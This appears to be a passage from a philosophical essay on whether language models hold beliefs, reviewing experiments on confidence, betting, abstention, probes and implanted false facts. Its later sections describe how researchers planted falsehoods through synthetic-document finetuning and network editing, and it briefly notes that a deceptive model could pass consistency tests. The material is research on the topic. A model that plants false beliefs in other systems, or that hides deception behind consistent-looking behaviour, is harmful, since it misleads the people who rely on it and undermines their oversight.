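Opinions of this sort guide only what we say, as did the beliefs of the chatbots Frankish described. He grants people a wider range of desires because their words are connected to so many of their other actions. An agent that sends the flour van south and changes the baker's delivery time has begun to meet that condition. Neither a desire to chat nor a belief about which sentences are acceptable explains these actions well. The role-play objection is therefore stronger against a chatbot that only converses than against an agent that runs a depot.

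The objection may also rest on the idea that training on human writing already explains whatever a chatbot says, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that such an argument succeeds only if we can't accept both the explanation from training and the explanation from beliefs, and the explanation from training is the better one.

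They argue that the two explanations often don't compete. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a text prediction task and a reasoning task. Learning to predict text may involve learning to reason. The explanation from training is also less informative, because it fits any answer a model could give, so we can't use it to predict which answer the model will give.

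Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the north bridge closed this morning, and for the next hour the chatbot sends everyone south. It can't have read about the closure in training, so to explain its advice we have to mention that it now treats the bridge as closed. The blue blazer case is different because the model has read many descriptions of people getting dressed for work. Those descriptions explain what it said, and supposing that it believed it had a blazer adds nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar concession about consciousness. Human descriptions of experience in the training text plausibly explain why models describe experiences, whether or not they have any.

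### Believing without feeling anything

According to Shevlin, Searle makes consciousness a necessary condition of having thoughts that are genuinely about anything. On that view, an unconscious machine would have no such thoughts, however many tests of reasoning and action it passed. Cohen's definition also conflicts with the functional account, because it makes belief a disposition to feel that something is true. Schwitzgebel's objection is milder, since an unconscious machine could still match part of his stereotype of a believer.

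Schwitzgebel defends including conscious experiences in the stereotype by asking why we care what people believe. We want to know not only what a friend will say and do about a pair of plaid dungarees, but also what she privately thinks of them. In one example, a creature behaves just like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, but seeing them fills it with inner delight, or makes it experience only the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that this creature finds them hideous. A machine with no experiences is a different case, because it has no inner reaction that conflicts with its behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such beings probably differ.

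His term "belief*" lets us leave the question of consciousness open. He gives five rough conditions for a language model to have a belief*, and we can apply them to the proposition that the north bridge is open.

- If someone asks the model directly, it consistently says that the bridge is open.
- It frequently says so, or says things that fit, when the bridge matters to another question.
- It rarely says that the bridge is closed or that it doesn't know, and it rarely denies what plainly follows from the bridge being open.
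- When the open bridge and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes that or becomes readier to.
- All this stays fairly stable unless the model receives evidence that the bridge is closed.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one answer it first named iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt, which is correct. ChatGPT 4.5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. But he thought models already came close enough to meeting the conditions for widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have replaced both models he tested, so his examples are better for showing how to apply the conditions than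 for showing what machines can do now.

A single failure also doesn't show that a model lacks a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues note that models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks and not letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son." The standard answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and many models gave it even when the story said that his mother had died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Cappelen and Dever add that small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. These comparisons are a reason to discount occasional lapses, but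 not to discount a model's giving a different answer about the north bridge every time someone asks.

One can also take the middle position that machines accept propositions but do not believe them. On Cohen's definitions, a machine that feels nothing can't believe that the bridge is open, but it may still accept this, since a policy of relying on a premise requires no feeling. This position is attractive because it lets us describe the route planner's reasoning without crediting it with an inner life.

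However, Cohen holds that acceptance is voluntary, and the delivery program did not choose to plan from the sentences in its belief base. A language agent that adopts an assumption for one task and drops it for the next comes closer to choosing, though it usually does so because someone has told it to. A more serious difficulty is that the company's program had one store for what the drivers' reports supported and another for what the rules required it to assume. If machines can only accept, the program accepts the contents of both stores, and we have no way to say how they differ. Yet they differ much as the dispatcher's opinion of the bridge differs from the premise she uses to plan her routes.

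We would soon want a word for what the first store contains, and "belief*" would do. Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument about beings who have the same experiences and behaviour as us but a different internal architecture. If we called their state "schmelief", we would still need a third word for what belief and schmelief have in common, and for most purposes that word would be more useful than the other two. The argument is weaker when the beings have no experiences, because we care about experiences. But an engineer who wants to know why a van went south cares only about what the program relied on.

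Grzankowski and colleagues propose a similar term, "F-belief", for an internal state that meets Fodor's conditions. They defend it as a real kind of mental state, though human belief may involve more. A system that behaved in all the right ways without any inner representation could have the belief* that the bridge is open, but not the F-belief.

Shevlin recommends replacing the yes-or-no question with several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others, and how much feeling goes with it. He notes that biologists who study vision in general count both vertebrates and many insects as seeing, even though their light-sensitive cells work by different mechanisms. A chess computer would score badly on the second scale because its information is useless outside the game. The depot's agent might score well on the first two and zero on the third, and those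 scores would describe it more accurately than a yes or no. Someone who agrees with Searle that belief requires consciousness will reply that only the third scale matters.

### Which thing would be the believer

Suppose two dispatchers use the same chatbot. One tells it that the north bridge has closed, and the other doesn't mention the bridge. From then on, the chatbot recommends the south bridge in the first conversation and the north bridge in the second. Under a functional test, the believer is whatever is ready to rely on the north bridge being closed, but several things might fit that description.

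The trained network is an obvious candidate for the believer, since both conversations use the same billions of numbers that the company fixed during training. But then the network seems to believe both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, or else to have no belief about it. Frankish is unwilling to count the network in the abstract, because an abstract thing can't cause anything. He settles for a physical copy running on a server, though he allows that there may be a case for a believer that exists only during one chat.

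Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea in response to the problem of instability. If someone asks a chatbot for poetry one day and plays chess with it the next, we could say that they have dealt with two agents, each with its own beliefs and desires. The chess-playing agent wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Differences between conversations would not then show that a single believer keeps changing its mind.

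A further reason to choose the conversation comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that someone has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. The network's numbers stay fixed while people use it, so on her view the information they store would not count as belief. But a conversation can take in new information. If the dispatcher says that the bridge has reopened, the chatbot can start sending people north. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument leaves room for beliefs that arise during a conversation, even if the information stored in the network doesn't qualify. Such beliefs would last only as long as the conversation, but a belief can be brief, as when Price's motorist believed in his pool of water for only a second or two.

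The problem with this answer is that it multiplies believers. If a million people are chatting with the same model, a million short-lived believers think that Paris is the capital of France, all because of the same stored numbers. Treating the persona, the consistent character that training has given the model, as the single believer would avoid this, but a user can ask for a different character at any time, and the usual assistant does not rely on the smuggler's claim that the bridge is closed. We can count the assistant as a believer only if it is more than a part that the system plays, so we still have to ask who is playing it.

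Agents with a memory make it harder still to say what holds a belief. Suppose the depot replaces its agent's language model with a newer one but keeps the agent's notes. The agent reads in them that the north bridge is closed and keeps sending the vans south. The best candidate for the continuing believer is the whole program, including its notes, rather than either model. But the agent's information about the capital of France comes from whichever model it is using.

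It may therefore be a mistake to look for one believer behind everything a system relies on. We allowed that a company might come closer than any of its dispatchers to believing that a bridge is closed, and we can treat these systems in the same way by asking, for each proposition, how far the readiness to rely on it extends. It may extend only to the end of one conversation for news from a dispatcher, to every session of an agent for a note that the agent keeps, and to everything that runs on the network for a fact learned in training.

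This difficulty does not count against the functional account, which defines belief without specifying what kind of thing can have it. It would show that machines fail the test only if none of the candidates had stable enough dispositions. But it does affect how we should interpret experiments. If a model says in one conversation that the bridge is open and acts in another as if it were closed, it has contradicted itself only if the same believer was involved in both.

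## Do language models act on the beliefs they state?

A language model that says there is a 60 per cent chance that a bridge is open may not be ready to act on that estimate when it recommends a route. Several research groups have tested whether models' estimates and decisions are connected by asking for an estimate, asking for a decision that depends on it, and comparing the two.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

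Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating a language model's internal state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the states are generally true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to get things right.
- Coherence: they fit together, so that a model that represents "the bridge is open" as true represents "the bridge is not open" as false.
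- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way on different subjects, such as bridges and capital cities.
- Use: the model relies on these states in producing its output.

"Use" is the functional test, and a state could meet the other three standards without meeting this one. The log in our delivery program could be accurate, consistent and full of information on every subject even if the planner never read it. A functional account also doesn't require any particular belief to be accurate, since the van drove to a closed bridge because of a false belief.

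Economists often find out what people believe by paying them for accurate predictions. For example, they may pay someone who reports a chance of *x* an amount of 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. A person whose credence is 0.6 expects 76 cents if she reports 0.6 but only 67 cents if she reports 0.9, so she expects to earn most by being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also thought that models showed too little behaviour to interpret, since they only produced text and did not plan far ahead. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and can restart it with no memory of the last question. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or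 false and helps to determine the output.

Agents now plan and act far more than the models of 2024 did. Researchers have also found ways to test whether a model uses the beliefs it states by observing its behavior, even when no real money is paid.

### From an estimate to a bet

Suppose a model reports a 60 per cent chance that the north bridge is open. We offer it a bet that gains 2 points if the bridge is open and loses 1 point if it is closed. By the model's own estimate, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so it should accept. The bet breaks even when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the bridge is open, so the break-even chance is 33.3 per cent. In general, a bet that gains *r* points for each point at risk breaks even at a chance of 1/(*r* + 1).

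A refusal may mean that the model wasn't ready to act on its estimate, but it could also mean that the model is averse to risk or indifferent to points. We can infer as little from one refusal as from the driver's single turn to the north. Researchers therefore have to compare many estimates with many choices, and either make an assumption about the model's preferences or find a test that doesn't need one.

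### Choices that reveal more than the estimate

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues derived two tests that any roughly rational agent should pass, whatever its preferences, if it acts on the beliefs it reports.

According to the independence test, if an agent acts on its reports, its choices should carry no information about the truth beyond what those reports contain. A dispatcher might announce every morning that a bridge has a 60 per cent chance of being open, but send her vans north only when it turns out to be open and south otherwise. Her choices are better informed than her reports, so something other than the 60 per cent must be guiding them. If she acted on her reports, the bridge would be open equally often on the mornings she sent the vans north and the mornings she sent them south.

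The monotonicity test requires a model's choices to shift with its reports. As its reported estimate of the chance of a disease rises, the model should move towards actions that are better if the patient has the disease. An agent needs to pass both this test and the independence test. A dispatcher who reports a random percentage and tosses a coin to choose the route would pass the independence test, because neither her reports nor her choices contain any information.

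Yamin and colleagues gave these tests to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged patients in four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, children with fever, and children with unexplained crying. The first two settings used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatrics expert. The researchers ran 200 cases in each setting, five times each. The model estimated the chance that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and chose in a separate one whether to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer.

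All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the independence test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the model's estimate alone, and then from the estimate and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 6.2 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2 per cent for Llama. Some reductions were much larger than these averages, such as 22.4 per cent for DeepSeek on heart disease.

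The models did better on monotonicity. In nine combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the estimates rose. Six more were compatible with such a shift but didn't clearly show one. In one, Llama on fever, the choices shifted the wrong way.

An honest agent can fail the independence test if its preferences vary from patient to patient. Suppose a doctor underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease, but diagnoses it more readily in older patients because she thinks a missed diagnosis is worse for them. Her diagnoses would then predict who is ill better than her estimates do, even though she reports those estimates sincerely. Yamin and colleagues assume that preferences do not vary in this way. They argue that without some restriction, preferences alone could explain any pattern of choices.

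Passing both tests would show only that, in the cases examined, the model was indistinguishable from some roughly rational agent who held the beliefs it reported. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

They checked separately whether the models' estimates were consistent with each other. For example, the chance that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the chances with and without a particular symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models often violated this rule, and doing well on the other tests did not necessarily mean doing well on this one. We should expect this if someone can act on inconsistent beliefs, as Parikh's Carol did when she bet at inconsistent odds.

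### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a hidden number that influences all of its answers, including the figure it reports. They do not assume that the reported figure is the belief, and they ask how well the hidden number predicts the model's answers.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model judged from a patient's details whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

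The model answered 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the proposition was, to be answered with a percentage, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or a choice of range. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Four included an instruction to act if the chance was at least 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent. Four offered bets with matching odds, and four described matching losses from the two kinds of mistake. A bet at 2 to 1, for instance, should lead to the same choice as a threshold of 33.3 per cent.

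Let *z* be the hidden belief, between 0 and 1. For each decision *j*, Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* in this way:

ln[Pr(yes)/(1 − Pr(yes))] = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

*β*ⱼ, which must be positive, determines how sharply the model's choice responds to its belief. Together with *α*ⱼ, it also fixes the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose that for the 2 to 1 bet *β* is 4 and *α* is 2.77. The model is then equally likely to accept or refuse when *z* is one third, as it should be. It accepts 99 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.6 and 6 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2. If *β* were 0.5 and *α* were 0.347, the model would still be equally likely to accept or refuse at one third, but its belief would have little influence on its choice. It would accept 63 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.6 and 41 per cent of the time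 when *z* is 0.2.

The researchers fitted these numbers on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the model's three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

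The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored lower, and the weakest models' choices were only loosely related to any single number. Stronger models have since appeared, and they should be even more predictable if the trend continues.

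For the best models, the reported percentage alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. This is some reason to take a strong model's stated estimate seriously as a guide to its behaviour, but there is less reason to do so for a weak model.

These scores alone do not show that a model acts on its estimate correctly. The researchers fit a separate tipping point for every question, so a model could estimate 60 per cent, refuse the 2 to 1 bet, and still count as predictable, as long as it accepted the bet whenever its belief was high enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted tipping points with the instructed ones for three of the models. GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B had different tipping points for questions that should have been equivalent, and the weaker models often needed a stronger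 belief before accepting something described as a bet. People are inconsistent in similar ways, and a person may refuse to bet on something she still believes is likely.

The number *z* also predicted choices in a format and in a domain that the researchers had left out of the fitting. For the most capable models these predictions remained highly accurate, and they hardly improved when the researchers allowed for two hidden numbers instead of one. These results make it harder to object that *z* only measures how ill the patient looks, and that any system that responded to age and blood pressure would give related answers to related questions. On a functional account, a single state that guides bets, diagnoses and votes in this way seems to do all we would want from a degree of confidence.

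The experiment also suggests that some of the belief belongs to the trained network and some to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a percentage five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from which passage it had written. So a model can reach different beliefs about the same Werewolf player in two conversations that contain the same evidence. Answers given after one passage usually helped predict the model's choices after another, but answers given after the same passage generally predicted those choices better.

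### Answering in spite of doubt

Other results are much less favourable. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer an exam question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and abstaining scored 0. A model with confidence *c* in its answer earns an average of *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ* points by answering, which is at least 0 only if *c* is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*). A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99 per cent confident when the penalty is 100.

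The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of about 51 per cent. At that level, answering with a penalty of 10 loses more than 4 points per question on average. For penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 12 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the ten models tested, with 62 per cent. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

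All ten models scored better when the researchers applied the correct rule to their stated confidence for them, and GPT-5 nano lost almost nothing. The models' confidence also hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. This is appropriate for a belief, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be wrong. But the models' decisions should have changed with the penalty, and they didn't.

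In a similar experiment, models' choices did fit their estimates of their own chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to write short computer programs. A model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. All the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overestimated their chances, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. They accepted too many contracts because they expected to succeed.

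In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 235B, the confidence rating generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. He found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

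By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this is good evidence of use but poor evidence of accuracy. If belief must also respond to truth, as Shah and Velleman hold, a rating that mainly predicts what a model will stand by is less like a belief than it first appears. But the ratings were somewhat related to correctness, and people also defend opinions with more confidence than their evidence supports.

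### Why the results disagree

The results may differ partly because the studies tested different models. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested the later GPT-5.6 and found that consistency rises with capability. Age cannot fully explain the difference, though, because models in the contract experiment made rational decisions despite being older than some of those that did not abstain.

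*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates losses caused by a wrong estimate from losses caused by not following the estimate. Suppose the true chance that the bridge is open is 60 per cent, so refusing our bet at 2 to 1 loses 0.8 points on average. If a model reports 30 per cent and refuses, the whole loss comes from its estimate, because 30 per cent is below the break-even chance. If it reports 60 per cent and still refuses, it loses the 0.8 points by not following its estimate.

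Researchers gave models tables of past cases from which they could work out the true probability. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost nothing, nor did Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort. On harder problems these models began to lose, mainly because their estimates were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost heavily even on simple problems, mainly because it didn't act on its estimates. Even when the researchers told it the probability, it chose the best action only 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, which would have helped their models. But DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned in the abstention experiment and still answered when it should have abstained.

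The tasks also differ in that a Werewolf bet concerns someone else, while in the abstention experiment the model was in effect betting that its own answer to an exam question was right, and the alternative was to leave the question blank. Wang and colleagues suggest that training and public rankings encourage models to always answer. Researchers could test this by showing a model another student's answers and letting it bet on them at the same odds. If its bets then followed its confidence, the problem would be the habit of answering rather than a general failure to act on estimates.

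I think the studies disagree mostly because their measures treat the model's desires differently. Yamin and colleagues allow it almost any preferences. Barkan and colleagues work out its attitude to risk from its choices, and in their main analysis Smolin and Wilder work out its tipping points. Wang and colleagues tell the model how many points it loses for a mistake and assume that it wants to avoid losing them. If it would rather answer than score well, its answering is weak evidence of what it believes. Similarly, a driver who is paid by the hour to wait might head for a bridge even if he believed it was closed. Sun and colleagues cite later work by Yamin's group in which models tended to go back to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user gave them.

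This defence has a limit. If a model answers every question, its answers give no evidence that its stated confidence guides them, whatever its preferences. And a user who tells an agent that a mistake would be disastrous needs it to act on its doubts according to her preferences, not different ones that make its behaviour look rational.

These experiments also raise the question of what counts as acting. In nearly all of them, the decision is another piece of text, such as "accept the bet", and nothing further happens. Price distinguished using a proposition as a premise from merely expressing it. A hypothetical bet is somewhere in between, since the model has to draw a practical conclusion but that conclusion has no consequences for it.

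### What a probe can read and what a model uses

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small language model released by OpenAI in 2025, navigate a grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 steps.

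The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to estimate where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, rather than relying on its statements about its position. They also used its moves to estimate the value it assigned to being in each position. They then compared the value of its actual move with that of the best move, given the position the probes estimated. They call the difference the belief-action gap.

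Suppose the probes indicate that the agent has a credence of 0.8 that the north bridge is open. Going north is worth 10 to the agent if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, while going south is worth 6 either way. Going north is worth 8 on average, so if the agent goes south, its belief-action gap is 8 − 6 = 2. If the agent knew for certain whether the bridge was open, it could expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The difference between 9.2 and 8 is the value of perfect information, which the researchers count separately because the agent can't be blamed for lacking that information.

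When the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to move without reasoning, its average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.268 after it had reasoned. A clearer representation of its position does not explain the smaller gap. The probes could place the model within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before it reasoned, but only 60.8 per cent of the time afterwards.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its beliefs. That is plausible, but the fall in the gap is hard to interpret. A less confident estimate can shrink the gap even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the credence in our example drops to 0.6, going north is worth 6, the same as going south, and the gap disappears. The researchers also estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not measured on quite the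 same scale. And predictions of the model's moves based on those values were poor, with 29 per cent correct before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different situation, the model tended to choose the move that fit that reasoning rather than the one that suited the actual grid. Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers pushed the activity towards a particular move at a place in the network where a probe could read how settled the model's decision was. This produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a push in a random direction.

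As with the Othello model, a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the model's internal activity. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to alter it. Even then, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Okcu and colleagues' changes may have missed the part of the network that mattered, and they acknowledge that the model may still have been using the information. Kumaran got a positive result with Gemma 4. He found a direction in its internal activity that correlated with its stated confidence, and pushing the activity along that direction changed how often the model later abstained. He does not claim that the confidence rating caused the abstention. Both seem to come from one underlying state, just as a driver's statement "it's open" and her turn to the north both come from her belief.

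### Starting from behaviour

Even if a probe detects something the model uses, that thing may not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should study what a model does in many different situations before looking inside it for what produces that behavior.

One of their reasons is that a probe may detect something other than truth. Researchers train a probe for truth on sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". But experts widely believe nearly all of the true sentences, so the probe could succeed by detecting expert belief instead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not detected truth in general. Later probes have done better at this,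 and Friedman and Duede accept that some of them may meet the standards of accuracy and uniformity.

Their main reason is that a probe can't separate belief from acceptance. A premise that a model merely accepts may also influence its output, apply to many subjects and fit with its other premises. According to Bratman, acceptance varies with the practical context and belief does not, so to tell them apart in this way we have to observe the model in different circumstances.

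Friedman and Duede support this approach with an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce a weak electric field and find their way in the dark by sensing how objects distort it. Researchers had studied their brains by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals resembled those of other fish, while prey disturbed only a small part of the field. When they applied small, local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

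Friedman and Duede take a language model's environment to be a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede think varying these conditions could answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, without settling whether it has beliefs.

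Their argument leaves much to be tested with the probe. Behaviour can suggest that the same state produces a model's reports and its bets, but a model that worked out each answer afresh might behave in the same way. On a functional account, such a model could still have the belief, since it would be ready to rely on the proposition whenever it mattered. Someone who agrees with Fodor that beliefs are inner representations would need to know which kind of model she had, and she could find out only by experimenting inside it.

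The betting experiments partly separate belief from acceptance. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the odds ranged from 2 to 1 up to 19 to 1, and for the strongest models a single number predicted the choices at all of these odds, as we would expect of a belief. But the researchers never asked a model to proceed on a premise that its evidence contradicted, as the highways office's letter rule required of our dispatcher. They could test this by telling an agent to plan every route as if the north bridge were closed, while drivers kept reporting that it was open, and then having an employee ask it for the quickest way home or offer it a bet on whether the bridge is open.

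## Do language models reason from the facts they are taught?

When a model correctly answers a question about a well-known fact, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned from the fact or repeated an answer from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching the model something false, since little of its training data will state the consequences of a falsehood.

Suppose researchers train a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the model answers "450°F" when asked for the temperature, it may only have learned to complete a sentence. If it reasons from the claim, it should also choose 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for ovens that run hotter and wear out sooner when it estimates what a bakery spends on maintenance.

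Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks like these in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The model has read nothing that contradicts these.
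- Events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious errors, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and not the square.

The researchers tried three ways of implanting each fact. The first was to put it in the model's standing instructions, using whichever of 20 persuasive versions written by Claude worked best. The second was to edit the network directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which changes what the network associates with a subject, for example by linking the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the falsehood were true, and the researchers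 trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Using the falsehood in other tasks

Some of the tests were practical tasks, such as writing the oven code. Others were questions about consequences of the false fact that did not mention it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, or requests for rough estimates that depended on it. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one.

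The instructed and trained models usually relied on the falsehood in practical tasks, except when it was egregious. They also relied on it when working out consequences and making estimates. The edited models mostly did not. One falsehood was that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether finance students should take more psychology courses, the instructed and trained models recommended the courses and cited the invented research on Fibonacci ratios. The edited model weighed both sides and did not mention the research.

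The scores for the most recent events are less informative than the others, because even the original model often gave answers that fitted the false versions. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false versions, in which these events did not happen, were more plausible than the truth. The judge also left out ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that clearly fitted either the true or the false version.

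Slocum and colleagues ran another experiment that more directly separates repeating the falsehood about cakes from reasoning from it. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how much the documents differed from each other. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but they did much worse when they had to apply the falsehood to something else. On a functional account, only the models trained on varied documents came close to believing it.

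### Holding out against doubt

Slocum and colleagues then tried three ways to get the models to reject the falsehoods. They told some models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked others to find the error in a passage that contained the falsehood. In the third test, another language model argued against the falsehood over four turns.

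The trained models mostly kept the falsehood unless it was egregious. The instructed models often gave it up, and the edited models did badly throughout. One falsehood was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in August 2022, by 52 per cent to 48, removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters had in fact rejected the amendment. After the warning about false training, the trained model still said that it had passed, while the instructed model said that voters had defeated it.

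Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, or pieces of words. Its position changed during the reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Its reasoning about cakes mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still ended with 450°F.

Resisting an argument does not always show belief, and it is not always reasonable. In the Kansas debate, the opposing model mainly objected that such a narrow result could not have had such immediate legal effects. A person who remembered the vote that way would be right not to change her mind over this objection. But the trained models also stuck to the falsehood when the researchers pointed out facts that conflicted with it, often by saying vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. People do this too,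 and we usually say that they do believe the claim, but too stubbornly.

### The false law of gravity

The trained models were least consistent about egregious falsehoods. One model was trained on a false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. Under this cube law, doubling a planet's distance from its star would reduce the star's pull to an eighth, rather than a quarter. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, the model correctly identified it as false.

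A likely explanation is that the training added the cube law without removing the rest of what the model had learned about physics. When a physics problem requires a law of gravity, the model uses the one from its recent training. But a request to find the mistake in a passage implies that something there is wrong, and the cube law conflicts with almost everything else the model had learned on the subject. The false claim about the Kansas vote has fewer connections to the model's other knowledge. When the researchers asked the model trained on that claim to find the error in a similar passage, it raised a confused objection about whether a court was still blocking a six-week ban, and repeated that the amendment had passed.

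Schwitzgebel would probably say that the model is in between believing and not believing the cube law, and Marley-Payne would probably say that it believes the law for one task but not for another. The model is worse off than David Lewis, who held three incompatible beliefs about the streets of Princeton, because Lewis could bring his beliefs together and correct them permanently. If a user started a new conversation and set a physics problem, the model would presumably use the cube law again, however well it had criticised the law in an earlier conversation.

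### What probes found

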